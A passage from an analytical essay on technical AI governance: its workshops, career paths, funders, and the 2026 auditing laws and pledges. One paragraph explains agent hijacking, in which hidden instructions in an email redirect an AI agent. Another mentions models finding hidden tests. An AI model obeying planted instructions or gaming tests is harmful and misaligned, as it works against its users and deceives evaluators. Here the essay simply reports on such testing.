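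MIRI's papers also don't include a collaboration that could have begun in Vancouver. Barnett and Scher had already written together in 2025, and in 2026 they submitted separate papers. Rahman's co-author on the telemetry paper, Sabiha Tajdari, was not among the authors the year before.

Ioannou's case is closer to an exchange in which people rotate between fields. On the day of the second governance workshop, Ioannou was in another room, helping to run a workshop on symmetries in neural network parameters. One person's schedule is weak evidence, and Ioannou may well continue to work on both subjects.

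### Do the strands meet?

If technical AI governance is one field, some researchers should work across chips, evaluation and verification. Hardly anyone could have done so within the 2025 workshop, because only three of the 163 authors (Lennart Heim, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani) signed more than one paper. That is normal for a one-day meeting, so what researchers publish elsewhere is better evidence.

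Research on chips overlaps with research on verification. Gabriel Kulp co-wrote the 2025 paper on chip mechanisms, the report on verifying international agreements, and the study that recognised training from a chip's power cables. MIRI's six papers have a similar range, and none is mainly about evaluation. Scher's paper on research bans and the two that Cankaya led are about verification. Rahman's two are about detecting training on chips or spreading it over many sites. In the sixth, *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

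Others treat evaluation as central. The organisers of the second workshop gave "evaluations, safeguards, and access controls" as their examples of technical AI governance research and did not name chips. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) says technical AI governance developed around the problem of making advanced AI systems measurable. It also uses the workshop's acronym, TAIGR, to name a family of methods, and searches tens of thousands of titles and abstracts for terms belonging to that family. So the name is spreading, but someone who read that paper would probably describe the field quite differently from someone who read MIRI's six.

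In a talk in Washington in March 2026, Bucknall pointed out that someone who uses a model over the internet can't easily tell which version has answered. The company may update the model without notice or switch to a compressed version when demand is high, so an evaluation of last month's version may be of little use in judging today's. Bucknall argued that compliance reports and incident investigations also depend on knowing the version. His suggested remedies range from disclosure to attestation by secure hardware, for which an evaluator would need help from people who work on chips and verification.

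This is the best argument for treating the work as one field, but an evaluator could just as well use attestation as a finished service, as a chemist uses a balance without studying how to build one.

Verification researchers have also begun to meet separately. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes an event on the assurance and verification of AI development, which brought together over 100 researchers and engineers on 17 May alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a major computer security conference. The choice of conference suggests that the organisers, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, expected to find many of the people they needed in computer security, though the subject also included confidential evaluations by third parties. Verification and hardware researchers now seem to form one community, while evaluation researchers form a related one that shares the name "technical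 AI governance" and some of the same organisers.

### Meetings for officials, lawyers and computer scientists

FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, also organises the Washington conference, where researchers can speak directly to policymakers. The first drew more than 150 people on 31 May and 1 June 2025, and the second more than 200 on 30 and 31 March 2026, according to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026). Bill Foster, the congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, spoke at both.

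Many of the technical speakers know each other from ICML. Heim, Wei, Bucknall, Sarah Cen and Robert Trager all appear in *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025* (2025), FAR.AI's account of the first conference, and all five organised or wrote for the Vancouver workshop seven weeks later. In 2026, people from that workshop gave four of the seven main talks. This overlap is stronger evidence of a community than the return of three authors, because the two events have different hosts and audiences. But the group of interpreters is small, and most of them were already prominent in the area.

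The strands also appear together more visibly in Washington than at ICML. In 2026 Reuel spoke there about the validity of evaluations, and Dominic Rizzo, of the company zeroRISC, spoke about open-source security chips. An official could easily conclude that they belong to one field, but the programme doesn't show whether they would use each other's work.

In December 2025, a workshop at EurIPS, a European machine learning conference in Copenhagen, addressed private governance, meaning insurance, certification and other ways to oversee AI that complement regulation. The *call for papers* (EurIPS, 2025) invited work in two streams, one for less technical papers on markets and governance and one for technical tools. Its reading list puts an article on liability insurance in the first stream and a method for watermarking language models in the second. Sorting papers this way is easier than finding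 two kinds of reviewer for each, but it lets lawyers and engineers stay in their own streams.

Soder and Carlos Mougan, two organisers of the Vancouver workshop, are also named on the page for EurIPS's *Beyond Regulation* (2025), the final title of the Copenhagen workshop. It was also non-archival and accepted work that had already appeared elsewhere. Regulatable ML, a workshop on the related subject of machine learning that regulators can oversee, has similar rules. Its *Call for Papers* (2025) specifies anonymous review and no archival publication. By contrast, the third International AI Governance Workshop (AIGOV) publishes five-page papers in its proceedings unless their authors opt out.

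The International Workshop on Technologies for AI Governance is a separate series with almost the same name as ICML's workshop, and it uses the same acronym, TAIG, as the Vancouver organisers did. Borghesi (2025), in *2025 International Workshop on Technologies for AI Governance (TAIG)*, announced an edition in Bologna in October 2025, alongside the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The call from TAIG (2026) is for a workshop in Hong Kong on 27 and 28 November 2026. Its topics include regulation, the alignment of AI with human values, human oversight, transparency and bias, but not hardware or verification. None of the three organisers it names helped to run either ICML workshop. Counting venues by name would combine the two series, although they seem to serve different groups.

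### Where finished papers go

Most of these meetings are for early or short work. Authors mostly publish full papers formally in the parent fields' venues, as Reuel and colleagues did with their list and METR did with its time-horizon paper. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency published *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), a 44-page study of how to govern systems that people control through written instructions.

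Machine learning conferences also have position tracks for arguments about what researchers should do. According to interface's *Position Paper at ICML*, Reuel, Soder, Bucknall and Trond Arne Undheim used ICML's track to argue that governments lack the technical tools and expertise their AI policies require. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) cites one NeurIPS position paper arguing that the conference should lead scientific consensus on AI policy, and another on how to compare success rates in red teaming. But position papers made up only 3 per cent of submissions to ICML 2026.

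Some papers fit neither of these tracks well. ICML's main track emphasises new methods, experiments and theory, while its position track is for viewpoints rather than new technical results. If an engineer takes an old technique such as attestation and carefully works out what a regulator would need to change, the paper may not be novel enough for main-track reviewers and may contain too much engineering for the position track. A security conference might take the paper, but only if its reviewers consider the regulator's problem interesting.

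### What a dedicated journal would change

A journal of technical AI governance could accept that paper because it solves a governance problem. Unlike a workshop, the journal wouldn't have to win a conference slot every year, and its editors could build up a pool of reviewers who learned to judge both the technical and governance sides of a paper. The editors could also demand revisions. By contrast, ICML's suggested timetable for 2026 workshops left three weeks between paper submission on 24 April and the last date for decisions, which is enough time for reviewers to spot an error but rarely enough for an author to rerun an experiment.

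Replications would benefit most from a journal, which could publish an attack on Rahman and Tajdari's classifier together with their reply. Editors who handled papers on both chips and evaluations would have to decide what counts as adequate evidence in each, and the two areas might begin to share standards.

There are good reasons not to start a dedicated journal yet. Machine learning researchers would probably get more credit from their colleagues for a NeurIPS paper than for one in a new journal. Journals are also slow for a subject that depends on current policy. The executive order behind one of Reuel and colleagues' problems was revoked before a journal published their list. Mirror symmetry also developed without its own journal at first.

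The Hong Kong workshop is the closest thing so far to a dedicated publication. Its organizers ask for two-page abstracts first and full papers by 31 December 2026, and plan to publish the peer-reviewed papers in a volume of Springer's *Lecture Notes in Computer Science*. Final versions are due at the end of February 2027. The volume will cover technologies for AI governance, but quite possibly without a chapter on chips or verification.

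## Who does the work: training, first jobs and career moves

A dedicated journal would need reviewers who can judge both the engineering and the policy in a paper. The supply of such reviewers depends on how people enter the area, and especially on whether anyone now trains in technical AI governance from the start. Whether anyone does is also the strictest test of whether the area has become a creole, a mixed language that people learn as their first.

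For this test, a practitioner counts as native if their doctoral research or first research job was in technical AI governance, and as an immigrant if they first did a doctorate or worked as a researcher in a parent field. An immigrant who has since returned to that field counts as rotating. Fellowships count as research jobs, but internships, consulting and management don't.

### The organisers of the ICML workshops

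ICML names nine organisers across the two workshops, all of whom have public biographies.

| Organiser | Main training or research field | Latest post | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Bucknall | Mathematics, engineering science | Doctoral student, Oxford | Native |
| Anka Reuel | Computer science | Doctoral student, Stanford | Native |
| Lisa Soder | Technology regulation | Policy officer, EU AI Office | Native, less clearly |
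| Kevin Wei | Law and machine learning | Research scholar, GovAI | Native, less clearly |
| Carlos Mougan | Machine learning | EU AI Office | Immigrant |
| Fazl Barez | Artificial intelligence | Senior researcher, Oxford | Immigrant |
| Robert Trager | Political science | Co-director of an Oxford initiative | Immigrant |
| Maike Osborne | Machine learning | Professor of machine learning, Oxford | Immigrant, still in parent field |
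| Siddharth Swaroop | Machine learning | Postdoctoral fellow, Harvard | Immigrant, still in parent field |

Bucknall and Reuel are the clearest examples of researchers trained in technical AI governance itself. Bucknall took degrees in mathematics and computational science, then worked as a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and as a technical adviser to AISI, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Ben Bucknall*. His doctoral research is on technical AI governance, according to *Benjamin Bucknall*, a profile published by the research training programme MATS. Reuel's doctorate is in computer science. Her research questions, listed in the Belfer Center's *Anka Reuel*, include how to ensure that benchmarks are valid and which technical tools can support governance.

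The other two natives qualify through their first research jobs. Soder took a master's degree on technology regulation and competition law and worked as a strategy consultant. She then held fellowships at GovAI and the RAND Corporation, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Lisa Soder*. Someone classifying careers strictly could call her a policy researcher who works closely with engineers. Wei has a law degree and a master's in machine learning, and was a RAND fellow from 2023 to 2025. RAND's *Kevin Wei* lists their main research interests as technical AI governance and AI law. But Wei had already studied Chinese AI policy as a master's student in Beijing, so policy arguably came first.

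Most of the people who came to the field from elsewhere are easier to classify. Trager was a professor of political science at the University of California before he moved to Oxford, according to IGCC's *Robert Trager*. Barez has a doctorate in artificial intelligence and previously worked as a research scientist at Amazon and Huawei, according to CSER's *Fazl Barez*. Mougan described his doctoral research on his personal web page, *Carlos Mougan*, as a study of what explainable machine learning is and how to evaluate it.

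The rule fits Osborne and Swaroop badly because it assumes that people do one thing after another, and both work on governance without having left machine learning. Osborne, whom ICML listed as Michael A. Osborne, co-directs Oxford's AI governance initiative while holding a chair in machine learning and running a doctoral training centre for autonomous machines, according to ELLIS Oxford's *Maike Osborne*. Swaroop, in *Siddharth Swaroop*, describes translating AI policies into technical requirements as one part of a research programme that is mostly about how models adapt what they have learned.

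These counts show that natives exist, but they are very weak evidence of how common natives or rotating specialists are. Even if the nine were a random sample of everyone in the area, the Wilson interval for the share of natives would run from about 19 to 73 per cent, and the share of rotating specialists could be as high as 30 per cent. The sample is also far from random. Six of the nine have posts or affiliations at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which Trager and Osborne lead, and four signed the problem list by Reuel and colleagues. Someone who tried the work for a year and went back to machine learning would be unlikely to organise a workshop on it, so the absence of rotating specialists from the sample is almost worthless as evidence.

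### Doctorates in older departments

In technical AI governance, Oxford comes closest to having the teachers, syllabus and beginners that turned microwave electronics into a creole. Its Technical Safety & Governance (TSG) Lab has two principal investigators, Barez and Trager, two research fellows and four graduate students, including Bucknall. Students there are in the same small group as an AI researcher and a political scientist.

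But the lab belongs to the Department of Engineering Science, and its name covers safety as well as governance. Barez researches the internal mechanisms of neural networks, according to the University of Oxford's *Fazl Barez*, so some of his students may be doing interpretability research, which is an established part of machine learning. The syllabus is the weakest evidence for a new field, because Barez teaches Oxford's course on AI safety and alignment, according to the Connected Life Summit's *Dr. Fazl Barez*, and Reuel and colleagues treat that subject as mostly separate from technical AI governance.

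Reuel works in two laboratories at Stanford, and neither has "governance" in its name. Her advisers, Mykel Kochenderfer and Sanmi Koyejo, both helped write the problem list, but Koyejo is an associate professor of computer science who works across machine learning, neuroscience and healthcare.

Other students have chosen the subject too. Stephen Casper is a doctoral candidate in computer science at MIT who specialises in technical AI governance and safety, according to the conference page *Speakers and Panelists*. Aidan O'Gara, who led the 2025 paper on chip mechanisms, is in Oxford's engineering department. Benjamin Harack studies AI verification in Oxford's politics department after a decade as a software engineer and manager, and has specialised in semiconductor physics, according to the University of Oxford page *Benjamin Harack*.

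Bucknall and Reuel bring the number of doctoral students to five. None is taking a degree in technical AI governance. Four are in engineering or computer science and one is in politics, though Reuel's advisers use the area's new vocabulary themselves. All five were still students in their latest biographies, so we can't yet tell from their careers whether people who start out in the area stay after graduating.

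Some people trained in technical AI governance already teach it to others. O'Gara, for example, leads a stream on it at MATS, a short programme in which newcomers do research under a mentor. This is the best sign so far that the area can train its own researchers, but it is only one programme, O'Gara hasn't finished his doctorate, and his students may not stay in the area.

### People trained in two parent fields

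A few people have trained separately in a technical subject and in law or policy. Kevin Liao, a doctoral candidate in electrical engineering and computer science at MIT, also has a Harvard law degree, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Kevin Liao*. Aneesh Pappu has master's degrees in machine learning and public policy and is doing a doctorate in electrical engineering, according to Stanford Law School's *Aneesh Pappu*. He has worked on privacy at Google DeepMind and on audits of social media at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation.

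In Galison's terms, they are bilingual. Liao could presumably explain an attestation protocol to a judge and a rule of evidence to an engineer without using a hybrid language. With enough people like this, governments could get good technical advice while the parent fields stayed separate. The route is slow, however, since a law degree and a technical doctorate can take eight years or more.

Bilinguals can also return to either of two careers. Liao will clerk in 2027 for the chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, a step towards a career in law. Keshav Narayan went from a master's in machine learning to law school and a summer fellowship on AI policy, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Keshav Narayan*. The coding rule can't sensibly classify either of them until they have held a research job for some time.

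### Fellowships and loans

Fellowships can give people a first research job in the area. Soder held fellowships at GovAI and RAND, and Wei held one at RAND for about two years. Fellowships also retrain people from elsewhere. Barez was a RAND fellow after completing his doctorate and working in industry.

The fellowship run by the think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) mixes policy specialists and technical researchers. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* (2026) lists Yvette Bourcicot, who has spent more than two decades in national security and technology policy and helped to write the first US Defense Department framework for governing AI-enabled weapons. It also lists Matteo Bulloni, a technical researcher who is changing careers. A large intake alone would not show that the area trains its own people. One would also need to know how many fellows already had research careers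 and where they worked three or four years later.

Horizon and TechCongress, two American programmes, place people with technical skills in government, where they help officials and legislators rather than learn to do research. Fellows may return to their previous work afterwards, as part of a rotating exchange, or stay and perhaps become very good policy advisers, but neither path makes them researchers native to technical AI governance.

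The EU also borrows staff. Luca Massarelli, a technology specialist at the AI Office, is a seconded national expert, lent to the European Commission by a national body for a limited period. His background is in academic research and national cyber defence, according to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*. The Commission also hires technology specialists directly, so two people with the same job title can have quite different prospects.

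### From workshop to regulator

Mougan's move is one of the easiest to trace. He helped organise the Vancouver workshop in July 2025, and by 7 December he was speaking for the EU AI Office in Copenhagen. According to the EurIPS (2025) programme, he and his colleague Wout Schellaert discussed how to keep evaluations of systemic risk proportionate. An evaluator has to decide how much testing a risk justifies, and a regulator who gets this wrong either misses dangers or wastes a company's money.

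The EurIPS workshop page still listed Soder under interface that day, but she has since joined the AI Office, where she works on best practices for developers of frontier AI. Two of the eight organisers of the first workshop have therefore gone to the same regulator. If Mougan returns to research on explainable machine learning in a few years, the rule will recode him as rotating. It is too early to distinguish people who have moved permanently from specialists who will eventually return to their original field.

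Bucknall, Soder and Wei have each changed employers several times without leaving the area. All three have worked at GovAI and are affiliated with the Oxford initiative. Soder and Wei were both at RAND, and Bucknall and Wei were both at AISI. The labour market is small, but people can evidently stay in it for several years.

Bucknall was a technical adviser at AISI and Wei a visiting researcher, and both then moved on. Neither post looks like the start of a government career. Both times the institute drew on an outside expert temporarily, as in a rotating exchange, but two biographies can't show how it treats the rest of its staff.

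### Job titles and promotion

Some organisations now name posts or teams after the work. Soder was "Acting Head Technical AI Governance" at interface, according to interface's *Lisa Soder*, and MIRI has a standing Technical Governance Team. A standing team gives a newcomer colleagues who do the same kind of work and a job that can outlast a single project. Other employers use broader titles. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, made Amy Winecoff its Senior Technologist in March 2026 to lead technical work on AI and online platforms (*KGI welcomes Amy Winecoff as Senior Technologist*, 2026).

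Job titles form a career ladder only if people can rise from one to the next, and the biographies show just a little of that. Soder rose from summer fellow to acting head of a team, but her next title, policy officer, no longer refers to technical work. Wei went from fellow to visiting researcher to research scholar, and it isn't obvious that any of these ranks above the others.

The European Commission's AI Office has become an important employer. It has 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In a call for applicants, the European Commission (2026) estimated about 40 more openings over 2027 for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals.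 All are for contract agents, a separate category from the Commission's permanent officials.

The senior posts have been harder to fill. The office had no head of AI safety from its creation in June 2024 until December 2025, when the job went to Matthieu Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy. Bertuzzi (2025) also reported, in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, that the office still had no lead scientific adviser. The choice of Delescluse is reasonable, since a head of unit may need to know the Commission better than the models, but it gives technology specialists little reason to expect that technical work alone will lead to the top of the unit.

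In universities, departments in the parent fields decide who gets tenure. Daniel Ho, who had a paper at the 2025 workshop, directs a Stanford laboratory for regulation, evaluation and governance. His named chair is in law, and he is a professor of computer science only "by courtesy", according to Stanford University. A courtesy title recognises a scholar's work in a second department that is not their main employer. Ho was already established enough for this not to matter much. A new graduate would have to persuade a computer science department that a better way to audit a model counts as computer science, or a law school that it counts as law.

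Swaroop's publications suggest how a young researcher might respond. His two papers on legal liability for AI agents went to a NeurIPS workshop in December 2024. The journal and main-conference papers he lists for 2022 to 2025 are about machine learning methods and how people use them. This is one person's list, and the liability papers may have been at an early stage. But a committee in machine learning would probably give him more credit for the other papers, so anyone who wants a permanent post has a good reason to keep governance as a second subject.

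### Should specialists stay?

The founders of technical AI governance have sometimes asked machine learning researchers for help they could give without leaving machine learning. According to interface, the position paper that Reuel, Soder and Bucknall co-wrote for ICML ended by asking these researchers to prioritize the tools that policies depend on but nobody has yet built, and to work more closely with policymakers.

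The best argument for rotation is that technical skills go out of date quickly. At the rate METR measured between 2019 and early 2025, the time horizon of leading models grows more than tenfold in two years. Someone who stopped doing research two years ago may have good instincts, but about models that are no longer used. A specialist on a one-year rotation from a laboratory brings recent experience and returns with some understanding of what officials need.

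This assumes people in governance jobs stop using their technical skills. That is plausible for someone who drafts guidelines, but AISI's testers work directly with leading models and are probably more up to date than many academics.

When specialists rotate, teams also lose tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and rarely write down. An experienced evaluator may recognise from a transcript that a model has found the hidden tests, or know which environment tends to fail on long runs. METR's contractors took at least five times as long as its own staff on problems in its software, which gives some idea of how much slower work can be without this knowledge. That was only one codebase, and better documentation would narrow the gap, but a specialist on loan starts with the same disadvantage as the contractors.

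When technical staff stay longer, a unit has more experience and fewer people still learning the job. Suppose a unit has 40 technical staff on two-year terms, with start dates spread evenly, and each newcomer needs six months to learn the job. Twenty people leave every year, the average member has one year's experience, and a quarter of the unit is still learning at any time. With six-year terms, about seven leave each year, the average experience is three years, and only a twelfth of the unit is still learning.

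A specialist who advises on a single rule, such as how to count training compute, could do the job well in a year and then return to their previous work. Longer stays seem more useful for testing models and inspecting data centres, because the same people need to see successive models and chip owners to notice when one behaves differently from the last.

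## Who pays for the work and who asks for it

Whether specialists can stay in this work depends on who pays them, and funders usually want something in return. When Bucknall presented the problem list by Reuel and colleagues in July 2024, he said they viewed technical AI governance "strictly in service of socio-technical, political and other solutions". He was rejecting techno-solutionism, not discussing funding. But if the work exists to serve other people's solutions, its practitioners may not be free to choose their own questions.

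Doctors serve patients and engineers serve whoever wants a bridge, yet medicine and engineering are still fields of their own. A city decides where the bridge goes and how much to spend, but it can't decide how much weight a steel beam will hold. The client sets the task and the engineers decide what counts as a sound answer, which is the more important half of the agenda test.

The comparison with engineering is a little too optimistic, though. Technical AI governance has few clients, while engineers have many. The faults in a bad bridge eventually become apparent, but a government that receives a falsely reassuring evaluation may not find out for years. Even in medicine, trials paid for by a drug's maker favour the drug more often than other trials do.

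Much of the work that Bucknall described, such as checking whether a policy is feasible, starts with somebody else's proposal. Researchers who build tools have more freedom to start before a client asks, provided someone will pay for the work. Some, for example, design ways to check compliance with treaties that have not been signed.

### Foundations, governments and developers

Philanthropists are the most willing to pay for work that nobody has ordered. METR received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools donations for large projects. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has been a major funder of GovAI and of RAND's work on AI, and gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for AI and biosecurity. Three of the four native practitioners among the ICML organisers have worked at GovAI, RAND or both, so several of the posts through which people enter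 the area could close if Coefficient Giving withdrew its funding.

Foundations also help create demand for this work. In June 2026 Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment organisation, wrote to a California legislator in support of two bills on AI auditors and verification organisations. Both bills became law in September.

Governments have spent very different amounts. Britain set aside £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its institute, while Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for 2024. Government money comes with staff and official standing, but ministers can change the priorities at any time. Administration can also be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that under an earlier draft of one of the two bills, enrolling AI auditors would have cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year,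 the upper figure matching what Congress allowed the American institute for 2024.

AI developers fund some of this work and also provide access to their models. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists in creating an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, mainly for new evaluations and red-teaming methods. Access is probably worth more to an evaluator than money, because no grant can buy access to a model that its developer hasn't released. An evaluator can therefore depend on a developer without being paid by it. METR says it has not taken payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. It needed OpenAI's approval to publish its results on GPT-5.6 Sol.

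### What survived 2025

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Six months earlier, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) had listed some of the technical work under that order. The US institute had written guidelines for preventing misuse of increasingly capable models, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that housed it, had published frameworks on the risks of generative AI and a report on synthetic content.

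The revocation ended federal demand for reports on training runs. Researchers kept working on how to recognise training, but international agreements became their reason for doing it. The federal order's compute threshold also survived. Cooley (2026) explains that Illinois's new law on frontier models applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so people who learned to count compute for the federal order could use most of the same skills in Illinois.

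Renaming the institutes did more to change what governments wanted to know. In February 2025 the British government turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a team to study criminal misuse. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre's new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and guarding against foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome. It kept the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

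Fairness is the topic the government most clearly stopped asking researchers to study. According to WIRED, in March 2025 NIST sent the institute's outside research partners a new agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". This doesn't show how many researchers changed their plans, and some could presumably continue with university or foundation money.

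Other work continued under a new description. One example is testing for agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent does something its user never asked for. The American institute published research on this testing in January 2025. By the end of September, the renamed centre had run such tests on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The method was much the same, but the official reason had changed from safety to competition with China.

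On this evidence, researchers have a good deal of control over their methods but much less over their topics. The British institute also kept some research that doesn't fit well under the usual meaning of "security", such as its sketches of safety cases for models trained through debate. But topics that a government could describe as security did well, and a field that kept only those topics could hardly be called independent.

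Relabelling may continue, since Trump ordered federal officials in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their communications wherever the law allows, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Counting grants or projects by their titles will therefore be a poor way to find out what American researchers are doing.

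### New customers in 2026

| Source of demand | Main skill it calls for | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's powers over general-purpose models | Evaluation, and review of developers' own tests | Yes, with fines since August 2026 |
| Illinois's annual audits | Auditing of compliance, with technical help | Yes, from January 2028 |
| California's auditor registry | Auditing | Binds auditors from January 2029, but orders no audits |
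| California's verification organisations | Risk assessment and choice of methods | No, the scheme is voluntary |
| White House accord | Auditing or evaluation of safety controls | No |
| Developers' pledges on embedded evaluators | Evaluation inside a company | No |
| US-China AI dialogue | Incident analysis, and later perhaps verification | No |

The European Commission has the most power of these customers, and it is the only public authority in the table that can test a model against its developer's wishes. It can demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model or its source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An evaluator working for the Commission therefore doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill as METR does.

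Illinois legislators passed their law by 52 votes to 5 in one chamber and 110 to 0 in the other, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law requires audits of frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including the protection of model weights and the capability levels that trigger safeguards. Each year, an outside auditor must check whether the company complies with the law and its own framework.

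Auditing whether a company followed its own framework is quite different from asking whether its model is safe. The company decides how demanding the framework is, and a company that promised little could probably pass more easily than one that promised a lot. The audit is still useful because it could reveal that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run. But an auditor could discover that from records and interviews without knowing how to design the test.

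The Illinois law describes a competent auditor as one that has hired or contracted specialists in frontier-model safety. The auditor doesn't have to be such a specialist itself, so an accounting firm could meet the description by subcontracting an evaluation team. In *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that supported the bill, says people broadly expect developers to be able to use Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC. He thinks they might also turn to smaller research groups such as METR and Transluce.

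California has begun regulating AI auditors before requiring many audits. From January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone unregistered from selling or conducting a "covered" AI audit. An earlier draft defined this as an audit that a state law requires, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The state's law on frontier models doesn't require an audit. MLex (2026) describes the legislation as a first step in building the infrastructure for future audit requirements. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar prediction to CIO Dive.

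The companion law, SB 813, has the state designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the scheme voluntary and traces it to a recommendation by the governor's expert panel on AI. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of that panel's report, had also co-authored several papers at the Vancouver workshop. So researchers helped create this demand as well as respond to it. Brundage and colleagues had recommended third-party audits in 2020, well before any of these customers existed.

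The White House accord of 29 September is weaker. Six technology companies agreed to monitor their models, maintain an internal oversight team, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee review the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. The companies being audited would then have a large say in what the audit covers. American financial auditing faced the same problem, and after the Enron scandal, Congress created a public board in 2002 to set and enforce standards for audits of listed companies.

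That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also committed the company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator working inside a company could see test failures and abandoned safeguards that are left out of published reports. She could also grow used to the company's way of thinking, and because the pledge is voluntary, the company could end the arrangement.

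The United States and China agreed in September to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither measure limits what the two countries may train, so the agreement makes their governments possible customers for verification research but does not commission any. Evaluators and auditors, meanwhile, have mandatory work with deadlines. If this continues, differences in funding could move the two groups further apart, with evaluators shifting towards compliance work and verification researchers still dependent on foundations.

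### Auditors instead of researchers?

These laws could produce a licensed auditing profession without changing the research side much. Large accounting firms already have clients, insurance and procedures for managing conflicts of interest. They did many of the first independent audits that the EU's Digital Services Act required of the largest online platforms. A frontier developer looking for its first Illinois auditor may well prefer a firm its board already knows.

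AB 1405 makes this somewhat easier. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the bill exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its reporting and independence rules. If the state concludes that an accountant has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. Evaluation specialists who aren't accountants have no such board and would answer to the new registry.

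Registration isn't a full licence. The official summary of AB 1405 mentions fees, disclosures and rules of conduct, but no examination. A profession would need a way to exclude people who register and pay but can't do the work, and it would need to agree on what the work is. According to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, technology trade groups opposing the Illinois bill argued that certified auditors, audit methods and accepted safety standards did not yet exist. The centre considers this a weak reason to oppose the bill, and the audits don't begin until 2028. But the trade groups' claim is mostly right about the present.

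Desai (2026), the chief executive of an assurance firm, partly agrees. In *Schellman CEO*, she objects that the White House accord doesn't say who may conduct an assessment or what independence means, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews. Her company sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from such rules, but the accord does leave these questions open.

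Desai also points to an early attempt at a standard procedure. The American accountants' institute and the company AIUC have combined SOC 2, an established examination of a firm's controls, such as those for security, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The procedure covers products that businesses buy, but it isn't designed to settle whether a new frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

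Liability would be a stronger sign of a profession than a certificate. Financial auditors can face lawsuits and lose their licences over bad opinions, so they have a reason to follow a standard method and keep evidence that they did. Under the Illinois law, the lead auditor must sign the report. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Members of the public cannot sue under it. In California, an auditor who breaks the rules can lose their place on the registry.

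An early draft of SB 813 would have gone further by having courts presume, if a certified model hurt someone, that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators removed this presumption. It would have given companies a strong reason to buy certificates, and perhaps to look for the most lenient certifier. Without it, a developer gets little legal benefit from volunteering for certification.

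Legislators also weakened AB 1405's restriction on auditors working for the companies they audit. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law forbids seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. The change suits an exchange in which people rotate between roles, since an engineer could audit a developer in spring and join it in autumn. It also makes auditors' independence harder to trust, though the longer ban might have discouraged scarce specialists from auditing at all.

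The market for frontier audits is probably too small to support a profession by itself. If 12 developers each need one audit a year, and each audit takes ten people three months, the work amounts to 30 full-time jobs (12 × 10 × ¼). Most auditors would need other clients, such as companies that use AI in hiring or lending. High fees could also favour accounting firms over small research groups. If 50 registered auditors had to cover the running costs that California estimated for its earlier draft, each would owe between $100,000 and $200,000 a year, though the real fees may be much lower.

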